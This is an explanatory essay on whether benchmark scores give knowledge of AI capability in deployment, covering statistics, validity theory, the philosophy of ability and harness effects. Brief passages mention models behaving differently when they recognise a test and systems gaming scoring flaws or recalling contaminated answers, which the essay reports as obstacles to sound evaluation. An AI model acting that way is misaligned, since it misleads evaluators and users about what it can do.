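# Does success on a benchmark give knowledge of what an AI system can do in deployment?

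## What a benchmark score shows and what is inferred from it

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule that researchers use to measure and compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The items may be exam questions, programming problems, photographs to label or jobs to carry out on a computer. The system attempts each item, and its score is the average mark under the rule. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and prospective users read them to find out what the model will do for them. John Pavlus wrote in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) that the logic is very simple, and that anyone who wants to know what a model can do should devise a standardized test.

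*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka 2026) traces benchmarks to DARPA, the US defence research agency, which was a main funder of early AI. Researchers had made the agency large promises, and in 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set some students to build a good part of a visual system in a single summer. After years of disappointment, the agency needed a way to tell whether anyone was making progress. In the late 1980s it adopted the Common Task Framework, which consists of a concrete problem, public data for building systems to solve it, and a test on data that the builders have not seen. Funders could then see which system did better on that problem. Readers today often want to draw much broader conclusions from scores, about work that was not on the test.

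Suppose a consumer-advice service wants a language model to flag unfair clauses in contracts. To judge whether a model is fit for the job, the service's evaluator tests it on a benchmark of 1,000 contract clauses that lawyers have labelled fair or unfair. The model's answers match the lawyers' labels on 960 clauses, a score of 96%. The evaluator concludes that the model can find the unfair clauses in clients' contracts.

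Those clients and their contracts are part of the *deployment conditions*, which are the inputs, users, tools, instructions and stakes that a system meets in actual use. The test had its own conditions. At best these were *benign conditions*, in which nothing misleads the evaluator because the items are fresh and typical and the scoring is sound. The evaluator draws a conclusion about a *capability*, which for now can mean what a system can reliably do at a task, rather than what it happened to do on one test.

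### Why a true and reasonable belief may fall short of knowledge

An evaluator who believes a true conclusion does not necessarily know it, because the belief could be a lucky guess. A natural proposal is that knowledge is justified true belief, meaning that a person knows a claim if it is true, they believe it, and they have good reasons for believing it.

Bertrand Russell described a case that challenges this proposal. Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock and believes that it is two o'clock. Her belief is true, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. She has good reason for her belief, since clocks are usually right. Still, few people would say she knows the time, because the clock would have read two whatever the time was. Edmund Gettier's 1963 paper made such cases a central problem for the theory of knowledge, and philosophers have since disagreed about what else knowledge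 requires. Some require a causal link between the fact and the belief, and others require reasons that no further truth would undermine. A minority defend the proposal by replying that Alice's justification was too weak.

A benchmark score, like the stopped clock, can lead someone to a belief that is true only by luck. Suppose the model's training data contained the 1,000 clauses with their labels, and the model reproduced those labels on the test. Suppose the model is also good at finding unfair clauses. The evaluator's belief that it has this capability is then true, and 960 out of 1,000 looks like a good reason for it, but the model would have scored 960 without the capability. This matters in practice because the next model may also score 960 by recall and be useless to the clients, and the evaluator could not tell the two models apart by their scores.

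### The argument from score to deployment

Set out in full, the evaluator's reasoning has five premises:

1. The system scored high on the benchmark.
2. The score reflects the system's expected performance on items of that kind.
3. That performance comes from the capability.
4. Deployment does not differ from the test in ways that matter.
5. The evaluator's grounds for premises 3 and 4 are good enough for knowledge.

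So the evaluator knows that the system can do the task in deployment.

Most people who cite a score go straight from premise 1 to the conclusion. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, object that the field presents benchmark results as direct measurements of capability when they are inferences. They add that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability has already assumed some theory of what it means to be capable at the task. The five premises are one way to make such assumptions explicit.

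Premise 3 is false in a *disguised case*, where a system scores as if it had the capability but succeeds in some other way. Premise 4 is false in a *shifted case*, where the system has the capability the test measured, but deployment differs in a way that changes its performance. Premise 5 concerns the evaluator and can be false even when the other premises are true. Someone may be right that the performance comes from the capability and that deployment is relevantly like the test, but on grounds no better than those Alice's clock gave her. Premise 5 leaves out the evaluator's grounds for the first two premises because there are ordinary ways of checking them. A recount would show whether the model got 960 right, and whether the 96% holds for items of that kind is a fairly tractable statistical question.

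### From the test items to items of the same kind

The evaluator isn't interested in those particular 1,000 clauses, because no client will ever bring them in. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two quantities that are often both called accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance across the wider set of similar questions. Premise 2 is about generalized accuracy.

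Freiesleben and Zezulka put the same distinction in terms of error. The *empirical error* of a model f on a test of n items is the average of its errors on them:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an item, yᵢ is its label, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer, and ℓ is the rule that compares the answer with the label. If ℓ gives 0 for agreement and 1 for disagreement, the contract model's 40 disagreements make an empirical error of 40/1,000, or 0.04. The *expected error* is

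R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

where (X, Y) is a random draw from the distribution that the test items came from, and E stands for the average over all such draws. It is the error rate the model would settle down to on an endless supply of clauses of that kind. Nobody can observe it. The evaluator has to estimate it from the 0.04, and Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together are sufficient for doing so: the model is independent of the test data, the items are independent samples from one distribution, and there are enough of them.

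Independence of model and test data fails most plainly when developers train on the test items. It can also fail innocently, when a team looks at its score, adjusts the model and tries again, because the test data then influence the model. Google pointed out in a blog post on machine-learning competitions that the score can then keep rising while true performance stays the same. Hiding the data helps, and in July 2026 NIST announced an evaluation programme whose datasets model developers cannot see, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that the inference still holds under certain dependences, but with wider error bounds, so a larger test is needed.

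It is harder to check that the items were sampled independently from one distribution, and no direct test for this exists. Clauses from the same contract, by the same drafter, tend to be easy or hard together, so ten of them carry less information than ten clauses from ten contracts. It also matters which distribution the items came from. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) presents a benchmark of 50 research problems in theoretical physics and acknowledges that the spread of topics partly reflects whom the organisers knew, because they invited experts from their own networks. Tests are commonly built this way, which makes it unclear what counts as "items of that kind". If the lawyers in the contract example took their clauses from the terms of service of large websites, then 96% is an estimate for clauses from such terms, but not yet for clauses from leases.

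What counts as enough items depends on the precision the evaluator needs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a hypothetical, infinite "super-population" of questions, which lets him apply textbook formulas. Where each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error of a score s on n independent items (roughly, how far the score would typically stray from the true rate through the luck of the draw) is √(s(1 − s)/n). For the contract model:

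√(0.96 × 0.04 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0062

The standard error is about 0.6 of a percentage point. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, here from roughly 94.8% to 97.2%. If many evaluators each drew 1,000 clauses from the same source and built an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. With the same score on only 100 clauses, the interval would run from about 92% to nearly 100%.

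The formula can mislead when its assumptions fail. Miller recomputed the standard error for several published tests whose questions come in related groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the proper standard error was 1.34 points, about three times the naive 0.44. On RACE-H, another reading test, the correction made hardly any difference. In the worst case, each group counts as a single observation. If the 1,000 clauses had come from 100 contracts, ten from each, and the model had got either all or none of each contract's clauses right, the evaluator would in effect have had 100 observations and the wide interval that goes with them. The formula is also unreliable for very high scores on small tests. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 physics problems, or 98%, and the formula gives an interval that extends above 100%. A method suited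 to small samples gives an interval of about 89.5% to 99.6%.

Chance affects a score through the answers as well as the choice of questions, since a language model usually samples its output and may answer the same question differently on a second run. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part that comes from which questions are on the test and a part that comes from chance in each answer. Running every question several times shrinks only the second part. Chandra and colleagues ran their suite once for each agent and warn readers to keep the resulting uncertainty in mind. Many evaluators give no such warning, and a good number of published rankings would look different if they did. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing evaluations, reports a reanalysis of one public comparison in which a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

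One source of error does not average out at all. In the classical theory of tests, which psychologists developed for people, an observed score is a true score plus random error, φ = θ + ε, and the errors cancel over many items. Jo and Wilson argue that AI systems break this assumption systematically. They would write the result on an item as

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + εᵢ

where s(xᵢ) is a shift due to how the item is phrased, r(h) a shift due to settings such as the sampling temperature, g(c) a shift due to context such as the system prompt, and only εᵢ is noise. Suppose the contract benchmark introduces every clause with the same sentence, and that sentence suits the model. All 1,000 items then share the advantage, and so would the next 10,000. The estimate is still sound in its way, but it is an estimate for clauses introduced by that sentence, under those settings.

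### Wrong answers in the answer key

All of this assumes that the labels are correct. In the formula for empirical error, yᵢ is the answer the benchmark's makers wrote down, and they make more mistakes as the questions get harder.

On the physics benchmark, Chandra and colleagues at first judged that GPT-6 Astra had gotten several problems wrong besides the one it finally missed. They went back to the physicists who had contributed those problems and found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions. Once the physicists had corrected them, Astra's answer turned out to be right in every case. The team also found two problems whose wording left a convention open, and changed the answer key to accept the readings the agents had adopted.

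In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for such faults on a larger scale. Physicists audited answers on six physics benchmarks and attributed each failure to the model, the grader, or a defect in the question or its reference solution. On the three benchmarks drawn from public sources, the grader or the benchmark was at fault in 148 of the 152 cases they examined. One automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent (√6/18)P. After correction, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 61.0% to 87.2% on a benchmark in condensed matter theory and from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test across many disciplines.

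The rise on the condensed matter benchmark is more informative than the rise on Humanity's Last Exam. On the condensed matter benchmark, the auditors kept 49 of 50 questions, repaired 29 of them and used the same grader before and after, so the change comes from better questions and answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, they kept only 116 of 202 questions. The average went from about 96 right answers out of 202 to about 91 out of 116, so the smaller denominator alone accounts for the rise. On four of the six benchmarks, the auditors also looked only at questions where every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. Such an audit can find right answers that the key rejects but not wrong answers that the key accepts, so its corrections can raise a score but are very unlikely to lower it.

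For the contract model, both kinds of mistake matter. Suppose the lawyers mislabelled 30 of the 1,000 clauses. If all 30 are among the 40 on which the model disagreed with the label, the model was right on 990 clauses. If all 30 are among the 960 on which it agreed, it was right on 930. A score of 96% is then compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 93% to 99%. This range is wider than the sampling interval, and testing more clauses with labels from the same lawyers will not narrow it. An answer key can contain such errors without violating any of the three conditions. The 96% can be an excellent estimate of how often the model will agree with these lawyers, but the confidence interval does not account for the possibility that the lawyers are wrong about a clause.

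### Larger inferences and their conditions

Testing specialists in psychology and education have studied such questions for decades under the name *validity*, the degree to which evidence and argument support a given interpretation or use of a test score. Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt to AI an account by Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing, in which validity is a property of the interpretation, not the test. On this view, one can ask whether a particular conclusion from the 960 is valid, but not whether the contract benchmark itself is. They write this as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurement M of a set of models F, together with further assumptions A, implies the inference I. Justifying the inference requires stating A and finding evidence for it. Bigger conclusions need more of this support, as the table shows for the contract model.

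| Inference | Conclusion about the contract model | Conditions it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | It gets about 96% on clauses of the same kind | Model independent of the test data; independent items from one distribution; enough items |
| Extrapolation | It does as well on other relevant benchmarks of contract clauses | Performance holds up across related problems and data; scores on one metric are informative about others |
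| Conceptualisation | It is good at finding unfair clauses | The test problem describes the task; the data represent its classes; the metric reflects success at it |
| Decision | The advice service should use it | The decision rule reflects costs and benefits; it is fair across groups; it has no harmful effects on the wider system |

Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss one more inference, about whether any possible model could do better, which the evaluator does not need.

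Each row needs a different kind of evidence. Extrapolation is mostly checked by trying the model on other data. Models tested on ImageNet, the photograph-labelling benchmark that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, tend to keep their ranking on other image collections, but their absolute scores often drop steeply. Checking conceptualisation requires thinking about the task. A clause may be harmless alone but unfair in combination with another on page nine, and a benchmark that presents clauses one at a time doesn't test whether a model can spot this. The metric can also be misleading. If only 50 of the 1,000 clauses are unfair, a model that never flags anything scores 95%, and the contract model's 40 errors could all be unfair clauses it missed, meaning it caught only 10 of the 50. ImageNet's rule counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's five best guesses,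 so a model that offered "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" for a picture of a miniature schnauzer would get full marks.

Deciding to use a model needs a separate justification from interpreting its score. The evaluator may be justified in believing that the model is good at the task but not in deploying it, because of the harm a missed clause would do to a client.

In the five-premise argument, generalisation is premise 2. Extrapolation and conceptualisation bear on premises 3 and 4 but do not fully establish either. They extend the result to other benchmarks and to the task in general, whereas deployment is one particular advice service with its own clients, and it may be unlike all the benchmarks. Premise 3 is a claim about what causes the performance, and a model that relied on the same superficial clue in every available benchmark would do equally well on all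 of them. Some theorists of testing hold that a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure produces the scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard this as compatible with Kane's approach, since the causal account concerns what validity is and Kane's concerns how anyone could establish it. For premise 3, the causal claim has to be true and the evaluator has to have grounds for it.

Kane's approach comes with a procedure in four steps, to be repeated as often as necessary.

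1. Define the intended inference, with its scope. "The model understands contracts" is too vague to test. "With this prompt, the model flags at least nine in ten unfair clauses in the tenancy agreements our clients bring" will do.
2. Specify the conditions under which the inference would hold.
3. Collect evidence for and against each condition. The evaluator might have a second group of lawyers relabel a sample of clauses, count missed clauses separately from false alarms, and run the model on some recent agreements from the service's own files.
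4. Constrain the inference to what the evidence supports, and go through the steps again with the narrower claim.

Kane compares the steps of such an argument to the spans of a bridge. If one span breaks, the bridge is closed however strong the others are, so it makes sense to work on the weakest step.

When Freiesleben and Zezulka apply the procedure to ImageNet, they give up the claim that its error rates carry over to image classification in general, but keep the claim that a model that ranks higher on ImageNet tends to rank higher elsewhere. That is enough for researchers who want to follow progress in their field, but much less useful to the advice service. The evaluator can learn from a ranking that this model is better than its rivals, but not whether it is good enough. Conclusions about deployment are usually about absolute performance, and the error rates that measure it transferred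 badly.

The statistics are sound, but they support only premise 2. *Validity*, a chapter of Truong and Koyejo's textbook *AI Measurement Science* (2025), uses the example of a system that passed 430 of 500 questions to show that larger item pools and tighter intervals reduce the error in estimating performance on the benchmark's own distribution, but do not support the further inference to "strong reasoning ability". If the evaluator tested a million clauses instead of a thousand, the interval around 96% would shrink to less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the evaluator still wouldn't know how the system reached 96% or whether it would do as well on the clients' own contracts.

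## What it means for an AI system to have a capability

Whether the evaluator knows what the model can do depends on what the evaluator means by "can". "The model can find unfair clauses" may mean that it has found some, that it would find most of them under a suitable prompt, or that it will find most of them in the advice service's own software, with the service's clients. The benchmark result is nearly conclusive evidence for the first claim, weaker evidence for the second, and weaker still for the third.

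Since Noam Chomsky's work on grammar in the 1960s, cognitive scientists have distinguished *competence*, an underlying capacity, from *performance*, the use of that capacity on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a child may fail a test of whether she understands other people's false beliefs only because the wording confuses her. A model may likewise fail a question only because of its format, so failing a test does not show that the capacity is missing.

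Passing a test does not show that a system has a capability either. In 2024 the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin gave an account of what it means for a machine-learning model to be able to do something. *Representation in large language models* (2025) takes up their complaint that people often treat a good score as proof that a model is competent and a bad score as proof that it is not.

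### Kevin and the vases

Harding and Sharadin start with a deliberately naive protocol. A tester runs the model once, on one example of the task and under one set of *background conditions* (the prompt, tools, sampling settings and surrounding software). The tester concludes that the model has the ability if it succeeds and lacks it if it fails. Harding and Sharadin compare this with testing whether a man called Kevin can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries by handing him a single vase, in whatever light the room has.

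Kevin might guess right. Even a program that ignored its input and produced random text would very occasionally answer a question correctly. Harding and Sharadin's first requirement is therefore *reliability*. The more reliably a model succeeds, the stronger the evidence that it has the ability. How much reliability is enough depends on the task. A contract model that recognised one unfair clause in a hundred would be useless, but a chatbot that gave working instructions for a weapon one time in a hundred would alarm its developer.

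The second requirement is that an account should distinguish competence from performance. Kevin may do badly because he is distracted or the room is dark, but he still has the ability to spot forgeries. Similarly, a language model's results can improve a good deal when the prompt includes worked examples or asks for step-by-step reasoning, and even when the software splits the text differently into *tokens*, the fragments of words that a model processes. Harding and Sharadin think such changes affect how well a capability is elicited, while the capability itself stays the same.

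They call the third requirement *non-coincidence*. Kevin might have seen all these vases before, with their labels, and remember which is which. Or he might be separating the battered vases from the well-kept ones, in a collection where the battered ones happen to be the forgeries. Either way, he would sort these vases reliably in any light without being able to detect forgeries. Researchers have found real models succeeding in both ways.

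Non-coincidence doesn't require Kevin to work as an art historian would. If he had memorised every Ming vase in existence, or used a crude trick that gave the right answer on all vases, Harding and Sharadin would accept that he can detect forgeries. His success is a coincidence only if his method would give the wrong answer on some possible vases. Similarly, a superficial clue is a problem for the contract model because it would fail on other clauses, not because it differs from a lawyer's reasoning.

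### From "some conditions" to a conditional

The first two requirements suggest a definition that Harding and Sharadin call orthodox, since it is a version of what philosophers have called the orthodox account of "can" and "able". They also suggest that most people in machine learning already work with it:

*A model can do a task if and only if there are some background conditions in which it reliably succeeds across examples of the task.*

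On this definition, failure with a bad prompt doesn't show that a model lacks a capability, since a better prompt may exist, and one lucky answer is only weak evidence that the model has it. But "some background conditions" excludes too little. A method of prompting can be any rule for turning an example into an input, including one that writes the correct answer into the prompt. Given such prompts, any model that can copy a word will reliably label clauses as the lawyers did. By the orthodox definition, such a model can therefore find unfair clauses and, by the same reasoning, do almost anything else.

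To exclude this, Harding and Sharadin borrow from an old analysis of human ability, which goes back at least to David Hume: a person can do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. Whether a language model tries to do anything is a contested question that they would rather not have to answer. They replace trying with a condition on how best to explain the output:

*A model can do a task if and only if there are some background conditions in which the following reliably holds across examples: if the output is best explained as directed at the task, the model succeeds.*

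When the prompt contains the answer, the best explanation of the output is that the model is copying, so the output is no evidence of whether the model can judge clauses. For the third premise of the argument from score to deployment, the evaluator also needs "capability" to mean what a system can reliably do when its output is directed at the task.

The definition leads to a revised protocol. The evaluator runs many examples under several sets of background conditions, checks each output with a test chosen in advance, and discards those not directed at the task. If *a* outputs remain and *s* of them are successes, the evaluator uses *s/a* instead of the raw score. The model has the capability if this proportion is high enough in at least one set of conditions.

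Suppose that 700 of the contract model's 1,000 answers were directed at judging fairness and that 665 of those were right. The relevant figure is 665/700, or 95%. The model also got 295 of the other 300 right, which brings its overall accuracy to 96%, but those successes don't count. The two percentages are close in this example, but they need not be. If the check had found only 20 answers directed at judging fairness, all of them right, the figure would be 100%, but the evaluator would have learned very little, especially if those 20 clauses were unusually plain. Harding and Sharadin warn against claiming that a model has an ability in areas where it attempts the task on only a narrow range of examples.

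Philosophers studying human abilities found a well-known weakness in conditional definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) discusses Keith Lehrer's example of someone with a pathological aversion to red sweets, who would take one if they chose to but cannot choose to. The conditional is true, yet the person still seems unable to take a red sweet. Developers commonly train AI models on people's ratings of their answers, which makes the models attempt harmful tasks less often. Harding and Sharadin think this mostly doesn't change how well a model would do if it tried, since clever prompts or a little further training bring the behaviour back. If such training ever worked perfectly, the model would be in the same position as the person in Lehrer's example. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge this problem and point to a possible fix, which is to require that some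 action open to the model would in fact bring about the result.

### How to tell what an output is directed at

Harding and Sharadin offer a behavioural test for the new condition. An output is directed at a task if it changes when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and stays the same when the input changes in a way that does not. They give the example of a model that answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" with or without a misleading instruction before the question.

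| Instruction before the question | Change 23 to 24 | Change "+" to "plus" | Directed at addition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Output becomes 58 | Output stays 57 | Yes |
| Output 57 whatever the question | Output stays 57 | Output stays 57 | No |
| Output a random number from 50 to 60 | Output usually changes | Output usually changes | No |

All three outputs were correct, and only the changes tell them apart. One pair of prompts may not be enough. A model picking at random from the eleven whole numbers from 50 to 60 will repeat 57 one time in eleven, so the evaluator should make each change more than once. Testing the rival explanation directly also helps. If the model is repeating the number it was told to output, changing that number to 61 should make it answer 61.

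An output can pass the test for an attempt without being correct. Suppose a model answered 56 to 23 + 34, still answered 56 when the question was reworded, and answered 57 to 24 + 34. Each answer is one too low, but the answer changes with the sum and not with the wording, so the model would be attempting addition and doing it badly. The test is meant to identify attempts, and the protocol then counts how many succeed.

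Psychologists used experiments of this sort long before language models existed. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a keynote at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, recounts the case of Clever Hans, a German horse that answered sums by tapping a hoof. In 1904 a board of experts concluded that the horse's abilities were genuine. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans could not answer if the questioner didn't know the answer or if Hans couldn't see the questioner's face, though neither condition changes the sum. Hans had been reading people's expressions to know when to stop tapping.

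To apply the test to the contract model, the evaluator might take a clause that lets a landlord raise the rent without notice and add a fair notice period. The model should then stop flagging the clause. Changing only the tenant's name should not affect its answer. Because the model has only two possible answers, a legally important edit may not change the right answer. For example, a clause with two unfair terms is still unfair after one is removed. The evaluator therefore needs edits that turn an unfair clause into a fair one or the reverse, and a lawyer to confirm that they do.

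Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the test has limits. It cannot distinguish two capabilities that would produce the same outputs in every condition, as may be true of "real" understanding of language and mere sensitivity to which words go together. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, so there is little irrelevant left to vary. It can also be hard to say how much an item must be reworded to differ enough from a memorised original. Finally, behaviour never completely determines which explanation is best. An examiner can assume a good deal about how a person's mind works, but models are opaque, so choosing between explanations may require experiments on their internal workings.

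Harding and Sharadin also consider only changes that produce inputs the model might meet in the setting of interest. Testing whether a model can handle English leases, for example, doesn't require translating the clauses into Finnish. But the verdict then depends on the setting, so a model may pass with the changes relevant to one employer and fail with those relevant to another.

### Whether one success shows an ability

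Philosophers disagree about whether success entails ability, though it can sound odd to deny that a model is able to do what it has just done. Most of the disagreement concerns what they call specific abilities. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a trained tennis player standing on the service line with a racquet and a ball has the specific ability to serve there and then, while the same player miles from any court has only the general ability.

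Mandelkern (2024) argues in *Chance, Ability, and Control* that anyone who tries to do something and succeeds had the specific ability to do it. He describes Susie, a small child who throws darts wildly and hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. Many philosophers hold that ability requires control, which implies that Susie can't hit the bullseye even on the throw when she does. Mandelkern asks how likely Susie is to be able to hit it at 3 pm. The natural answer is 0.1%, but if ability required control, the answer should be zero, since everyone is certain that she lacks control.

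An opponent might suspect that people who give this answer are only estimating how likely she is to hit the bullseye. Mandelkern replies by supposing that there is only an even chance that she throws. The probability of a hit then drops to 0.05%, but the probability that she is *able* to hit the bullseye still seems to be 0.1%. In all his cases, being able to do something is at least as probable as trying and succeeding, as we would expect if trying and succeeding entailed being able.

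The strongest argument against the view that success entails ability comes from Boylan's *Does Success Entail Ability?*, which describes a darts player who never misses the board but can't aim. Before throwing, he knows that the dart will land in the top half or the bottom half. If success entailed ability, it would follow that he can hit the top or that he can hit the bottom, and neither seems true. If the board were divided into a million numbered regions, the same reasoning would imply that there is a particular region he can hit, which is even less plausible given that he can't choose between two halves.

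Mandelkern answers a similar puzzle about drawing a card from a shuffled deck. He thinks one of "she can draw a red card" and "she can draw a black card" is true, but nobody knows which, so nobody is in a position to assert either. If the same is true of the darts player, there is a tiny region he can hit, but he doesn't know its number. Readers who find that absurd will side with Boylan instead.

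Boylan does accept that the judgement changes after the throw. Once the dart is in the bullseye, even by luck, it is hard to deny that the player was able to hit it on that throw. He explains the change by arguing that ability depends on what would happen if the player acted, which is not settled before the throw. Santorio, in *Ability modals as causal modals*, warns that grammar may be distorting these judgements, since "she was able to hit it" often just means that she did. *Ability, control, and chance*, a 2021 blog post, proposes that "ability" has a weaker and a stronger reading and that only the stronger one requires control.

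The evaluator can leave this dispute open, because neither side thinks that one success shows a general ability, which is what the advice service is paying for. If Mandelkern is right, the benchmark shows at most that the model was able to label each of 960 particular clauses on one occasion. It may not show even that, because the principle he mainly defends applies only to those who try, and a model that was recalling labels was not trying to judge fairness, even in the thin sense of trying that Harding and Sharadin allow.

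General abilities also differ in the range of circumstances they cover. A tennis player who can serve only in still air, on a good court, with nobody talking, has a general ability to serve, but the Stanford Encyclopedia would call it *local*. A model that can find unfair clauses only with one carefully tuned prompt also has a local ability. It meets both the orthodox and conditional definitions above, but could still be useless to the service.

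Conversely, a system can lack an ability in general but have it in a particular setting. Harding and Sharadin point out that an auctioneer could employ Kevin the memoriser if only vases he had already seen ever came up for sale. Similarly, a model that had memorised the verdicts on one standard lease would work well in a town where every landlord used that lease, until someone issued a new edition.

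### Skill, state and situation

Ernest Sosa, a philosopher who treats knowledge as a kind of skilled performance, divides competence into three levels, which helps to identify what deployment can change. Carter, in *Virtue Epistemology, Enhancement and Control*, presents the division with Sosa's example of driving. The innermost competence is seated in the driver's brain, nervous system and body, and the driver keeps it while asleep or drunk. A fuller competence also requires the driver to be in proper shape, meaning awake, sober and alert. The complete competence requires the right situation as well, such as a dry road and enough light.

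An AI system's innermost skill is what the model's trained parameters provide. Its present state includes its instructions, its sampling settings and the conversation so far. Its situation consists of the inputs, users and tools it deals with. The match with Sosa's scheme is loose, because a tool may be part of the system's state or its situation, depending on where one draws the system's boundary.

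Deployment usually doesn't change a model's innermost skill, although a developer may change it by updating the model without changing its name. The model's state changes when the service puts its own instructions and forty pages of a lease before the clause. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test is also in a different state once the test is over. The situation changes when clients send phone photographs of crumpled contracts. In shifted cases like these, the model could keep the innermost skill that the benchmark revealed and still do the job badly, as a good driver may on ice.

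Carter notes that to test for the innermost competence, one asks whether a driver would drive reliably if in proper shape and properly situated. Depriving the driver of oxygen on a slippery road would not test for it. Benign test conditions, such as fresh, typical items and a sound scoring rule, make sense for the same reason, because they let an AI system's innermost competence show, if the system has it. But the better these conditions are, the less one can learn from the result about performance without them. Complete competence is a matter of degree, and Sosa's list of relevant conditions for an archer, in *The Virtue Epistemologists. Interview with Ernest Sosa* (2016), includes the distance, the light and how tired the archer is. An evaluator who wants to know about complete competence has to vary such conditions deliberately.

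### The model or the model with its software

So far "the model" and "the system" have been nearly interchangeable, but a capability may belong to one and not the other. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the mathematical function its parameters compute, which takes a list of tokens and scores each candidate for the next token. They count everything else as background conditions, including the procedure that picks a token from those scores. They regard this boundary as largely conventional. Their rule of thumb is that whatever evaluators hold fixed in all their tests may as well be part of the model, and that sufficiently elaborate software around a model makes a new model.

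What an AI system can do depends on whether its content filter counts as part of the system. If a perfect filter blocked every harmful answer before a user saw it, the model could still produce such answers, but the model and filter together could not deliver them. People asking what the product will do to its users need to know about the combination, but the model's own capabilities matter if its parameters could be stolen.

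The choice of software has changed scores on ARC-AGI-3 by about thirty percentage points. This benchmark puts an AI agent into interactive environments without telling it the rules or the goal. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup, according to results from the benchmark's maker, ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also reported that the perfect score came only with the adapted setup.

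The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a model's *harness*, the software around it, determines which tools the model can reach, what it remembers between requests and how its context is managed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses used to test an earlier version of the model. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The earlier version scored 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with the adapted one, at a cost of $19,000.

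OpenAI had found the same pattern in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, with retained reasoning and condensed conversations enabled, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

The Next Web's headline credits the harness instead of the model, which seems too quick. The model's parameters were the same in both runs. Nothing in ARC Prize's description suggests that the adapted harness supplies solutions to the games, as a prompt containing the answers would. It lets the model retain its earlier reasoning. If the outputs were directed at solving the environments, then on Harding and Sharadin's analysis the higher score is better evidence of what the model can do, and the lower score partly measures what it can do when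 it loses that reasoning.

For a company that plans to use the model, the more relevant figure is 70.3% if its software discards the reasoning between requests and 100% if its software preserves it, though neither test setup is likely to match the company's exactly. Harding and Sharadin think a fair comparison between models gives each one the conditions that suit it best, because identical conditions may handicap one more than another. That is reasonable for comparing capabilities, but a buyer who will run every candidate through the same software has good reason to prefer a test that does the same.

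### Some conditions and the conditions of use

Both the orthodox definition and Harding and Sharadin's require only that the model do well under *some* background conditions. This makes a capability relatively easy to establish, because an evaluator can try fifty prompts and needs only one that works, provided it works reliably, on fresh examples, with outputs directed at the task. Showing that a model lacks a capability is much harder, since there is always another prompt to try. Requiring only some conditions is the right standard for a regulator who worries that a model could help someone make a weapon, because a determined user can search for those conditions.

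The advice service will run the model under one set of conditions, which its staff may have chosen for reasons of cost or privacy. A model that performs well under some conditions may not perform well under these. Harding and Sharadin allow for a narrower claim about what a model can do in a particular deployment. To assess it, the evaluator uses examples like those expected in the deployment and holds fixed whatever users won't be able to change. For the service, that means testing the model on real client contracts, with the service's own software and instructions, and varying only the clients' documents and the wording of their questions.

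The choice between the two claims changes how much premises 3 and 4 each have to establish, but the five-premise argument as a whole has to establish no less. If "capability" means success in some conditions, the evaluator can support premise 3, that the performance comes from the capability, with one good setup and a check on what the outputs were directed at. Premise 4, that deployment does not differ in ways that matter, then has to cover everything specific to the service. If "capability" means success in the service's own conditions, most of premise 4 becomes part of premise 3. A benchmark that used a different prompt and clauses from the terms of large websites then gives premise 3 much less support.

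## High scores produced without the capability

Premise 3 of the evaluator's argument is that the contract model scored 96% because it can find unfair clauses. Researchers have found AI systems that reached high scores in other ways. A system may recall the answers because the test items or their solutions were in its training data (*contamination*). It may rely on a *shortcut*, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the test data but is not what the task is about. Or it may exploit a flaw in the scoring to get the mark without doing the task.

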